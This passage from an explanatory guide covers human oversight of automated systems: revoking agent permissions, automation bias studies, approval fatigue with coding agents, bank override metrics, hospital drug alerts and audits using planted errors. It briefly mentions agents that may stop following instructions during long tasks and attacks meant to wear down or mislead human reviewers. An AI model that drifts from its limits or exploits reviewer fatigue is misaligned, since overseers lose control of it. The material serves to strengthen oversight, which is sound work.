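Errors can also spread to later decisions. In the framework's example, an invented stock figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little. At the bank, the credit model may have used the merged record and put the baker in a worse risk band because of her daughter's missed payments. Separating the two records does not change her risk band or withdraw the refusal that followed. Somebody has to find which systems used the record while it was wrong and send the affected cases back through the ordinary override procedure.

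### Withdrawing access

An instruction to stop works only if the agent receives it and acts on it. If the agent is stuck in a loop or has passed part of the work to a second agent, the work may continue. The bank then needs to withdraw the agents' permission to change customer records, because this takes effect whatever they do next.

For the same reason, IMDA prefers limits built into the system to limits written into an agent's instructions. If the agent must not delete records, the bank can say so in the prompt, but the agent may stop following that instruction during a long task. The bank can instead give the agent an account without permission to delete anything. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA also recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible.

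Withdrawal is quick only if the bank has prepared for it. If an agent works through an employee's login, blocking the agent also locks out the employee. Under the framework, each agent should therefore have its own identity, registered in a central system and tied to a responsible person or department. Its permissions should cover no more than the task and should expire. Terminal 3, a company that uses an agent to run its payroll, issues a new authorisation for each monthly cycle. The authorisation sets out which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer, and the system blocks anything beyond those limits.

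The bank could let the clean-up agent write to customer records until six in the evening and let anyone on the duty team revoke that permission earlier. Before the agent starts, somebody should revoke the permission in a test copy of the database and confirm that the agent can no longer write to it. If the agent shares credentials with other software, the test will also show what else stops working.

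Cutting off access may leave the task in a worse state than an orderly stop would. It also doesn't reverse the mergers already in the database, so the bank needs an employee or another tool with write access to do that. If there is time, the duty team should try the ordinary stop first, but if the agent is still changing records a few seconds later, they should withdraw its access without waiting to find out why.

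## Making the right usable

A loan officer can have a written right to override the credit model and a clear procedure for using it, and still let the baker's wrong score stand. She may have too little time for the file, or see only the risk band. She may have forgotten how to assess a loan without a score. The software may make rejecting a score harder than accepting it, and her manager may dislike officers who disagree. Even people who face few of these obstacles often follow wrong outputs.

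### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists thought a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

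| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the images in front of them and gave the final ratings themselves. Most could evidently read a mammogram, yet even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have helped, rather than with no suggestion. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong in 30 percent of cases, but doctors may be less alert to rarer errors.

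Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, with and without an AI tool. In cases where the tool had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the tool, down from 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the tool. The studies may differ because an expert can look at a marked spot and recognise a normal variation, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category doesn't identify a spot to check, but 30 readings per group is too few to be sure.

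### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the same problem using a chatbot. They distinguish cognitive surrender, which is relying on AI without checking it, from deliberately handing over a task, as people do with a calculator.

The participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a loaf and a roll cost 2.20 euros together, and the loaf costs 2 euros more than the roll. The roll costs 10 cents, but many people would answer 20.

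In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80 percent of the time.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, so a wrong answer left them worse off than no help. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 percent compared with 65 percent for the others, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

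The study's design probably made the errors unusually hard to catch, because each wrong answer matched the participant's own likely first thought. An income of 420 euros for a working bakery, by contrast, looks odd, but the officer will catch the error only if she has time to check it against a bank statement.

### Time for each case

Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants in their second experiment only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit reduced the share of correct answers from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Regular users of the chatbot solved 20.4 percent of the puzzles it got wrong with unlimited time, and 12.1 percent with the limit.

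The time limit mainly made people worse at finding the right answer after they had rejected wrong advice. It did not noticeably increase how often they followed such advice. Across all three experiments, participants under time pressure replaced a wrong chatbot answer with the right one in only 6.2 percent of cases. In another 13.8 percent, they rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong, sometimes perhaps because time ran out. A hurried loan officer may similarly reject a wrong score and then replace it with a poor guess.

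Some employers allow very little time for review. Social media moderators often have seconds to judge an item that software has flagged, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). AI can also increase the amount of work people have to review. The Financial Times column in The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study of a US technology company, where higher productivity from generative AI came with mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

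A deployer can work out the time it needs before it assigns the work:

minutes per case = minutes to check a case + (share of cases overridden × minutes per override)

Suppose the bank's officer has to compare three entries in each application with the applicant's documents, and each comparison takes three minutes. She overrides 5 percent of the scores, and each override takes another 20 minutes because she has to run the model again, complete the record and inform the applicant. She therefore spends an average of 9 + 0.05 × 20 = 10 minutes on each application. With six hours for this work, she can review 36 applications a day.

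The bank receives 60 applications a day, which take ten hours to review, so it needs two officers. With only one, 24 applications a day will wait or go out unchecked. If her manager insists that she finish all 60, she has six minutes for each, enough for two comparisons, and every override uses the time for more than three other applicants.

Her capacity also falls when the model gets worse. If the data import starts dropping zeros and she has to override 15 percent of the scores, her average time per application rises to 12 minutes and she can review only 30 a day. A bank that plans for an ordinary week will therefore run short of review time when it most needs overrides.

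If the bank can't afford a second officer, it can have its one officer check less. Comparing only the income would take her four minutes per application including overrides, or four hours a day for all 60, but she wouldn't catch errors in the debts or missed payments. This is still better than asking for three comparisons and leaving her to skip some, because the bank would know which entries nobody had checked.

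### Something to check the output against

Time to review a result is of little use to an officer who can read only the model's output. According to the EDPS, the way the algorithm's results were presented in Poland's job centres made it hard for advisers to judge whether a result was accurate for a particular person.

Adding explanations to a system's recommendations has had mixed results in experiments. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and chose worse when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations can make people rely on a system too much. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people valued explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and they could gain something, such as money. Their work suggests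 that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias.

Good explanations probably differ from bad ones in giving the operator a fact she can check, such as the baker's recorded income. Simplicity can't be the difference. "Applicant's finances indicate elevated risk" is also simple, but it gives her nothing to check and may only reassure her.

Requests from AI agents often have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

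The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people seldom report an agent that worked properly, but they do suggest why users stop reading approval requests. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. Some users accept the risk of doing this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission, but this figure alone doesn't show that they are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who rejects only those 30 has an approval rate of 97 percent. A user who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only one of the harmful ones.

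To tell these users apart, somebody has to know which requests were harmful. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people get used to a prompt and stop reading it.

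The study has weaknesses. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to promote its "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but these were all dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmless commands it would have blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

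The same company's usage data suggest that people do object when they have something worth judging. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections presumably reflect taste, but a plan shows a user what the agent is about to do, which gives her a reason to read it. A deployer should therefore ask for fewer approvals, and ask for them when the person can still change the direction of the work.

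Many users have already reduced the number of approval requests themselves. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. A fall in manual approvals doesn't necessarily mean weaker supervision, because someone who watches an agent and interrupts it may supervise it better than someone who approves every step without reading.

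Approval fatigue may also become a security risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also gives Amazon's Bedrock Agents as an example of a better interface. These agents can ask for simple confirmation, or hand control back to a person who can change the details of an action or add information before the agent continues.

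### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

Many screens let a reviewer accept an output with one click but require a form to reject it. The form creates a necessary record, but requiring evidence only for rejection gives a tired reviewer a reason to accept.

The bank could require the same evidence whether the officer accepts or rejects the baker's score. She would first enter the monthly income from the bank statement. If her figure differed from the model's, the software would flag the difference and open an override record with both figures filled in. Accepting a score would then take a little longer, and rejecting a wrong one would take less time.

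This would work only if the software hides the model's figure until she has entered hers, because otherwise she can copy it. The design also can't help with errors outside the entries it covers. The EDPS warns that even the colours on a screen can encourage people to accept a decision too quickly.

### Recording a judgement first

A stronger version of the same idea is to have the operator decide the whole case before she sees the output. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent, and reports that some radiology departments encourage doctors to form their own view before they see the AI's result.

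In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, they gave several reasons about equally often, including that the AI's output had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

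People can therefore record a judgement first and still abandon it afterwards. Residents use the AI well when it prompts them to look at the image again, but they learn nothing about the patient from reassurance alone. These accounts came from the residents themselves, who may not have known why they changed their minds.

The first judgement also leaves a record of what the person thought without the model. If an officer first decides to grant 40 loans and changes her mind on 30 after seeing the model's score, the bank can examine those 30. Without that record, the bank would see only that she agreed with the model.

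The main drawback is time, because deciding a case in full takes 45 minutes and the three comparisons take nine. The bank could require a full decision for a few randomly chosen applications or for the largest loans, and use the shorter check for the rest. It should not require a first judgement that officers don't have time to make, because they will enter anything just to move on.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

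Making assessments without the model also keeps officers in practice. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly relied on AI became worse at finding problems without it. A loan officer who has spent three years only confirming the model's scores may still notice a missing zero, but she may not be able to interpret an unusual set of accounts.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator gets little practice at the ordinary cases but has to take over the difficult ones. The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the pilots relied on automation they did not fully understand and were poorly prepared to fly by hand when it failed.

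Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to the Straits Times column. A bank could have each officer assess one application a week without seeing the model's score, which would take 45 minutes, and then compare her assessment with the model's. New employees need more of these exercises because they have no earlier skill to preserve.

Practice does not keep people attentive. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. She only had to notice the danger and brake, but the car usually drove itself. US investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

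### Targets, rewards and blame

An operator who has the time, evidence and skill to reject a wrong output may still accept it if she expects a reprimand for rejecting a correct one, or if her targets reward speed.

Many formal reviewers in Australia's robodebt system passed on debt notices without properly checking them, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, because policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices and not their accuracy. They had the power to stop a wrong notice and could understand why it was wrong. More training would not have removed the pressure to send it.

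People may also follow their employer's wishes without being told to. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals who made decisions about recruitment or lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied. If a bank tells its officers to be fair but praises them for a low default rate, the praise is likely to influence their decisions.

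Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that incentives and feedback can help. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

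But much of the problem remained even with the incentives. Participants who received them solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles without the chatbot and only 45.5 percent when it was available and wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

Loan officers can learn the same day whether an income figure was wrong, while repayment takes longer to observe. The bank could therefore give them quick feedback on data errors and reward accurate checks, without paying them for each override. If a justified override turns out badly, how the bank treats the officer matters especially, because her colleagues will be watching.

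### A test of whether the right is real

The EDPS lists twelve wrong assumptions about human oversight. Among them are that operators know what to do, have the authority and the means to intervene, and intend to protect the people affected. The ICO expects reviewers to have suitable knowledge, experience, authority and independence, adequate training, a manageable caseload and some influence on senior decisions. Together, the two lists suggest eight questions that a deployer can ask about any override right:

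| Question | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|
| Does the operator know when to override? | She can name the grounds and has practised on outputs known to be wrong |
| Can she check the output? | She opens the original document during a normal case, without asking for special access |
| Could she decide the case without the model? | She has done so recently |
| Does she have time? | Her caseload multiplied by the minutes per case fits into her working hours |
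| Does a rejection take effect? | She rejects a test case, and the letter or payment stops |
| Is she free to disagree? | Her targets don't depend on volume or agreement, and her manager can't quietly forbid overrides |
| Does anybody act on her reports? | She can point to a fault that she or a colleague reported and to what senior staff did about it |
| Would the model be fit for use without her? | Tests before launch showed acceptable error rates without human correction |

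The last question reflects the EDPS's warning against using human reviewers to excuse a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes gave unsafe advice. Its providers assumed doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the advice.

The tester should ask the operators the questions and watch them handle a case, because a manager may only know what the policy says. Answering yes to most questions doesn't make up for a no on another. The robodebt staff could have passed the questions about power and understanding, but their targets discouraged them from using either. Poland's advisers would have failed on guidance, time and freedom to disagree.

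If the answer to any of the first six questions is no, the bank should not count the officer as a safeguard when it estimates how much harm the model could do. It can fix the problem, for example by hiring a second officer, or limit the model to cases where it is safe enough without her.

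## Checking whether overrides help

A loan officer with the authority, time and records to override the credit model may still make the bank's decisions worse. The bank can find out only by measuring the results of overrides, as Article 172(3) already requires some European banks to do for their credit ratings. US lenders have tracked overrides for decades, and their examiners' manuals describe what to count.

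### Overrides on either side of the cut-off

Many lenders set a cut-off score and refuse applicants below it. If the cut-off is 600, approving an applicant who scored 570 is a low-side override, and refusing one who scored 640 is a high-side override. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many US banks. Its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, explains that high-side overrides usually occur when the bank learns something unfavourable about the applicant.

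Each kind of override has its own rate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off, and officers refuse 35 of them and approve 45 of the 300 who score below it. The high-side rate is 35 / 700, or 5 percent, and the low-side rate is 45 / 300, or 15 percent. The overall rate is 8 percent, so reporting it alone would hide how often officers override the model's refusals.

A bank can also lower its override rates by changing what it counts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described one such practice in its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). Some banks sent applicants with scores between 190 and 210 to an analyst and left all of these cases out of their override figures. The OCC objected because decisions about marginal applicants are a good test of the scores. It wanted banks to use 210 as the cut-off, so that approving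 somebody with 200 would count as a low-side override.

Both regulators sort overrides by their basis. An informational override uses a fact that the model lacks, a policy override follows a special rule that management set, and an intuitional override relies on the officer's judgement, which the OCC called "gut feeling". The missing zero in the baker's income fits none of these types neatly, because the model was supposed to have the right figure. The bank therefore still needs its own code for wrong inputs.

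According to *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the FDIC's manual, examiners should expect a bank to use considerable caution in overriding a model that predicts losses well and reflects the bank's appetite for risk. A large number of overrides amounts to having no cut-off and makes it hard to tell whether the scoring works. The FDIC accepts a temporary rise while staff get used to a new system. Under its checklist, examiners review the number and types of overrides, confirm that managers read the override reports and track how the loans turn out, and determine whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans.

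It can also be a bad sign when staff rarely depart from the rules. The FDIC warns that if a bank has no exceptions to its lending policy, the policy may be too general to set clear limits. For example, hardly any decision could break a policy of "staff may use their judgment."

### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), doesn't mention overrides. It refers only to "overlays" and adjustments, which banks may need when a model no longer performs as expected. An overlay usually changes a model's results for a whole group of cases, such as all loans to restaurants, so the term doesn't clearly cover an officer who rejects one score.

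The older guidance was more useful on this point. The OCC (2011) told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. It added that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means the model needs revision.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a 1997 bulletin that had listed excessive overrides among the problems examiners were finding. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask banks about their use of both.

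The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A US bank that stops analysing overrides may therefore escape criticism, but it will have less warning that its model or its officers are making mistakes.

### The 10 percent ceiling

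Lenders sometimes repeat the rule that overrides should not exceed 10 percent. A reader asked the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) whether examiners treated a higher rate as a reason to look for discrimination. The newsletter replied that OCC examiners did use the figure, according to "the word on the street", but that the examination procedures did not include it. It suggested that lenders start their own audit at 5 percent or less and look for patterns by branch and loan officer.

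The 1997 bulletin didn't set a maximum override rate either, but asked each bank to choose its own. According to the bulletin, a reasonable rate depends on the product, on whether the bank uses the model to make decisions or only to inform them, and on how recently the bank introduced the model.

A ceiling of 10 percent also needs a stated denominator, because the bank with 1,000 applicants would pass on its overall rate of 8 percent but fail on its low-side rate of 15 percent. The figure does little harm as a prompt to look at some files, but as a limit it has the same fault as the clause "Overrides should be rare".

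### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate alone is weak evidence of whether overrides help. Of the two reviewers of 10,000 medical scans, Reviewer A overrides 13.5 percent of the labels and Reviewer B overrides 2.95 percent. A is better if a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary visit to a specialist, and B is better if the two are equally bad. A 10 percent ceiling on overrides would reject A and approve B in both cases.

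The bank learns more from a change in the rate. If its officers normally override 4 percent of scores and suddenly override 12 percent, the model, the applicants or the instructions have probably changed. The reason codes can help the bank find the cause. A jump in "wrong or missing input" suggests a problem with the data import, while a jump in "other" at one branch suggests the cause is the people who work there.

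### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns prescribers about possible problems such as allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. Many of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than learned models, but clinicians have overridden them so often that researchers have studied the results in detail.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of these overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0 to 95 percent. The same high override rate may therefore mean that doctors are ignoring important warnings at one hospital and that the software is giving unnecessary ones at another.

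One large academic hospital had the second problem. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that its doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and that a later review found 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which left about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75 percent and made doctors more willing to accept them.

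Some alerts fail because they appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert appears if a physician opens the record before the pharmacist has finished. Dismissing it is sensible, and training the physician to pay more attention to it would not help.

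A recorded override may not be a rejection. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which physicians overrode 92.2 percent. The most common reasons they gave were "will monitor as recommended", at 33 percent, and "will adjust the dose as recommended", at 27.1 percent. If the physicians did what they wrote, about 60 percent of the overrides followed the software's advice, and physicians rejected about 37 percent of all alerts.

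But a poor alert system doesn't make every override safe. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. The researchers randomly chose eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2 percent of the 496 appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. The sample doesn't cover clinicians who override less, and it doesn't show whether the alerts that people accepted were right.

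*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* concludes that managers shouldn't rely on a single override rate. It recommends that they also monitor how many alerts people receive, whether they can act on them, how quickly they respond, what reasons they give and what happens to patients afterwards.

### Comparing outcomes

The most direct measure is what happened after each decision. Suppose the bank's officers made 160 low-side overrides two years ago. As in the earlier example, a repaid loan earns 1,500 euros and a default costs 12,000, so a group of loans makes money if fewer than 11 percent default.

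| Reason code | Loans | Defaults the model predicted | Actual defaults | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive fact the model could not see | 100 | 20 | 8 | Gain of 42,000 euros |
| Other | 60 | 12 | 13 | Loss of 85,500 euros |
| Total | 160 | 32 | 21 | Loss of 43,500 euros |

The separate rows suggest that the bank should keep low-side overrides that cite a decisive fact and restrict those marked "other", although the total alone would suggest forbidding both. Applicants approved because of a decisive fact did much better than the model predicted, while those approved under "other" did no better than predicted. But with only 8 defaults among 100 loans, the first group's underlying default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent, so its profit might be luck.

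The default rate on a loan officer's overrides should be compared with the rate the model predicted for the same applicants, and with the rate at which the bank breaks even. According to Compliance Action, a lender has "concrete evidence" against an officer if loans that she made against the score are over-represented among those going bad. But applicants with low scores should default more often. If the bank's ordinary loans default at 3 percent and her overrides at 8 percent, her overrides will be over-represented among the bad loans even if they earn the bank money.

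Results for one person are imprecise, as in the bail study, and depend on which cases the person gets. A loan officer who handles all the new businesses will have more defaults than a colleague who handles established ones, even if her judgment is better.

The bank also has to keep its codes intact. The FDIC asks examiners to check whether banks remove the code from an exceptional loan once the condition that caused it has ended. Suppose an officer approves several applicants who have yet to supply a tax return. If the bank deletes the code for everyone who later supplies one, the loans that still have the code will mostly belong to people who never did, and the officer's approvals will look worse than they were.

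To check for discrimination, the bank should compare people with similar scores. Under the 1997 bulletin, examiners could start with applicants from one group whom the bank had approved through an override, then look for applicants from a legally protected group whom it had refused despite similar scores. If the refused applicants were equally well qualified, the bank had to explain the difference. The examiners could also start with high-side refusals in the protected group. The bulletin is no longer in force, but the method still works.

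The comparison is more informative when it separates overrides by direction. Canadian parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca described a scale that recommends a security level for prisoners. According to the testimony, staff departed from the scale 25 percent of the time for Black prisoners, choosing a lower level in 16 percent of cases and a higher one in 9 percent. The combined figure alone doesn't show that most of the changes were lenient. Judging whether staff treated Black prisoners fairly would also require the same figures for other prisoners with similar ratings.

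### Auditing accepted cases as well

The OCC wrote in 1997 that a borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. An audit can find an incorrect income figure or a breach of a rule much sooner, because the auditor only has to check the original documents.

The audit must include accepted outputs, since a bank that examines only overrides will never find a missed error. Suppose officers handle 1,000 scores in a month, override 50 and accept 950. Auditors check all 50 overrides and a random 100 of the accepted scores, and find eight wrongful overrides and four missed errors.

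The bank's larger problem is probably missed errors rather than unnecessary overrides. Officers correctly overrode 42 wrong scores, and 84 percent of their overrides were justified. But a sample of 100 accepted scores contained four errors, so all 950 accepted scores probably contain about 38. If so, officers caught only slightly more than half of the wrong scores. The estimate is rough because the sample contained so few errors, and the true number of missed errors could be as low as 15 or as high as 93.

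Auditors should decide each case before they learn what the officer did, using only the records she could have opened that day. For a forecast, they can check only the facts it was based on.

### Planting wrong outputs

Real errors may be too rare to test an officer, so the bank can insert some wrong outputs into her ordinary work and count how many she catches, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

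Suppose the bank plants 50 errors over three months and its officers catch 40. The catch rate is 80 percent, but another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p at 0.8 and n at 50, this becomes (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 67 to 89 percent.

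The test therefore shows that the officers catch well over half of such errors, but not that they meet a target of 75 percent. The bank would need roughly 250 planted errors to get a margin of about five points either way. Estimates for individual officers are even less precise. If an officer catches 8 of 10 errors, the interval for their catch rate is 49 to 94 percent, which is too wide to justify a reprimand or a bonus.

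To detect officers who simply reject a lot, the bank should also plant unusual but correct outputs, such as a poor score for a profitable bakery with large undisclosed debts, and count how many each officer rejects. Some of the planted errors should be hard to spot, because if every one is a missing zero, officers will learn to look for that.

The bank must also ensure that a planted error can't harm anyone. If an officer accepts a false score, the software has to stop the refusal letter and restore the correct record before anything else uses the false score. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, because people who discover a secret test may start to treat every real error as a trick.

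An audit can be poor even when officers catch most of the planted errors. If they catch 80 percent of the planted errors but only about half of the real ones, the planted errors were probably too easy.

### Outcomes that never appear

The bank learns whether a loan was repaid only if it made the loan.

| Model's recommendation | Officer's decision | What the bank learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grants | Whether the applicant repays |
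| Grant | Refuses (high-side override) | Nothing |
| Refuse | Grants (low-side override) | Whether the applicant repays |
| Refuse | Refuses | Nothing |

Thus only low-side overrides can be shown to be mistakes, so an officer judged on visible mistakes alone will learn to refuse.

High-side overrides also make the model look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and 50 of them would default. Officers refuse 60, including 20 of the future defaulters. The remaining 940 loans produce 30 defaults, so the bank records a default rate of 3.2 percent, although the rate would have been 5 percent without the overrides. This is one way overrides can compromise the validation of a model, a danger the FDIC mentions.

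Model developers use reject inference to try to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. The FDIC explains that lending to these applicants just to improve a model would be too expensive. The estimate depends on an assumption that the data can't test, and a bank that assumes the model is right will conclude that its officers were wrong to refuse. For example, if officers made 100 high-side refusals and 5 percent of those applicants would have defaulted, as the model predicted, the refusals cost the bank 82,500 euros. If the officers were right to be worried and 20 percent would have defaulted, the refusals saved it 120,000 euros.

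The bank can get better evidence in some cases. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it can compare strict officers with lenient ones, as the bail researchers did with judges. If a refused applicant borrows elsewhere, a credit register may later show whether she repaid that loan, though its terms may differ from the bank's.

The bank could also grant a random share of the loans that the model recommends but officers want to refuse. The FDIC's objection to the cost is weaker here, because the model predicts that these applicants will repay. With 50 such loans, the bank would expect to earn about 41,000 euros if the model is right and to lose 60,000 if a fifth of the borrowers default. The bank should leave out cases where the officer has proved an error or a loan would clearly harm the applicant. Such an experiment would be much harder to defend in a hospital.

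### What the results should trigger

The bank should decide in advance how to respond to each pattern, because a manager who sees the figures first can find a reason to do nothing.

| Pattern | First response |
|---|---|
| Officers miss planted errors although they had the time and records to find them | Retrain them, then test them with different errors |
| Overrides on one ground do worse than the model over enough cases | Remove that ground or require approval for it |
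| Overrides on one ground are nearly always justified | Correct the model or its data |
| Audits find serious errors in accepted cases, and nobody can tell which other cases are affected | Suspend the model |
| Similar applicants from different groups fare differently | Stop the overrides in question and re-examine past cases |
| Nobody has overridden anything for months | Plant errors to find out whether anyone is checking |

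Retraining staff is often the wrong response, though it is the easiest to order. It won't help an officer who has six minutes to do nine minutes of checks, or a physician whose software shows the same useless alert forty times a day.

Narrowing the right should affect only the grounds that failed. In the example of the 160 loans, the bank would require approval for low-side overrides coded "other" and leave the rest alone. The 1997 bulletin went further and told banks to phase out, as soon as possible, any overrides not shown to be effective. That would be too strict for rare grounds. If an officer cites a fire at an applicant's business only twice in five years, two cases are too few to show that such overrides are effective, but a fire is still a good reason to override.

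For the same reason, overrides that consistently improve results don't always call for a new model, though the 2011 guidance might suggest they do. If officers add a different rare fact each time, there is no recurring factor to build into a model, and the overrides are working as intended.

When the bank does change the model, a good test from the 2011 guidance is to compare the old and new versions' forecasts with actual outcomes. After the change, officers should override the model less often for the reason that prompted it. If they don't, either the correction has failed or officers are still correcting for a fault that no longer exists.

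Suspending a model requires the least proof when the possible harm is grave. A bank that finds four wrong incomes in a sample can search for the rest while officers check every new application by hand. A hospital that finds four wrong doses and can't explain them should stop using the software before looking for the cause.

### Overrides as training data

An override records what a person decided, and the person may have been wrong, so feeding overrides back into the model as corrections can teach it errors. Of Reviewer A's 1,350 overrides, 950 rejected correct labels. A model trained on all of them would receive more than twice as many false corrections as true ones. Training would also reinforce the 100 wrong labels she accepted. Reviewer B's overrides would be better training data, but about a third of them are also wrong.

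A's overrides would be useful as training data only after the specialist has seen the patients and the hospital knows who was ill. The bank should likewise train its model on corrected incomes and observed repayments, not on the officer's disagreement with the score.

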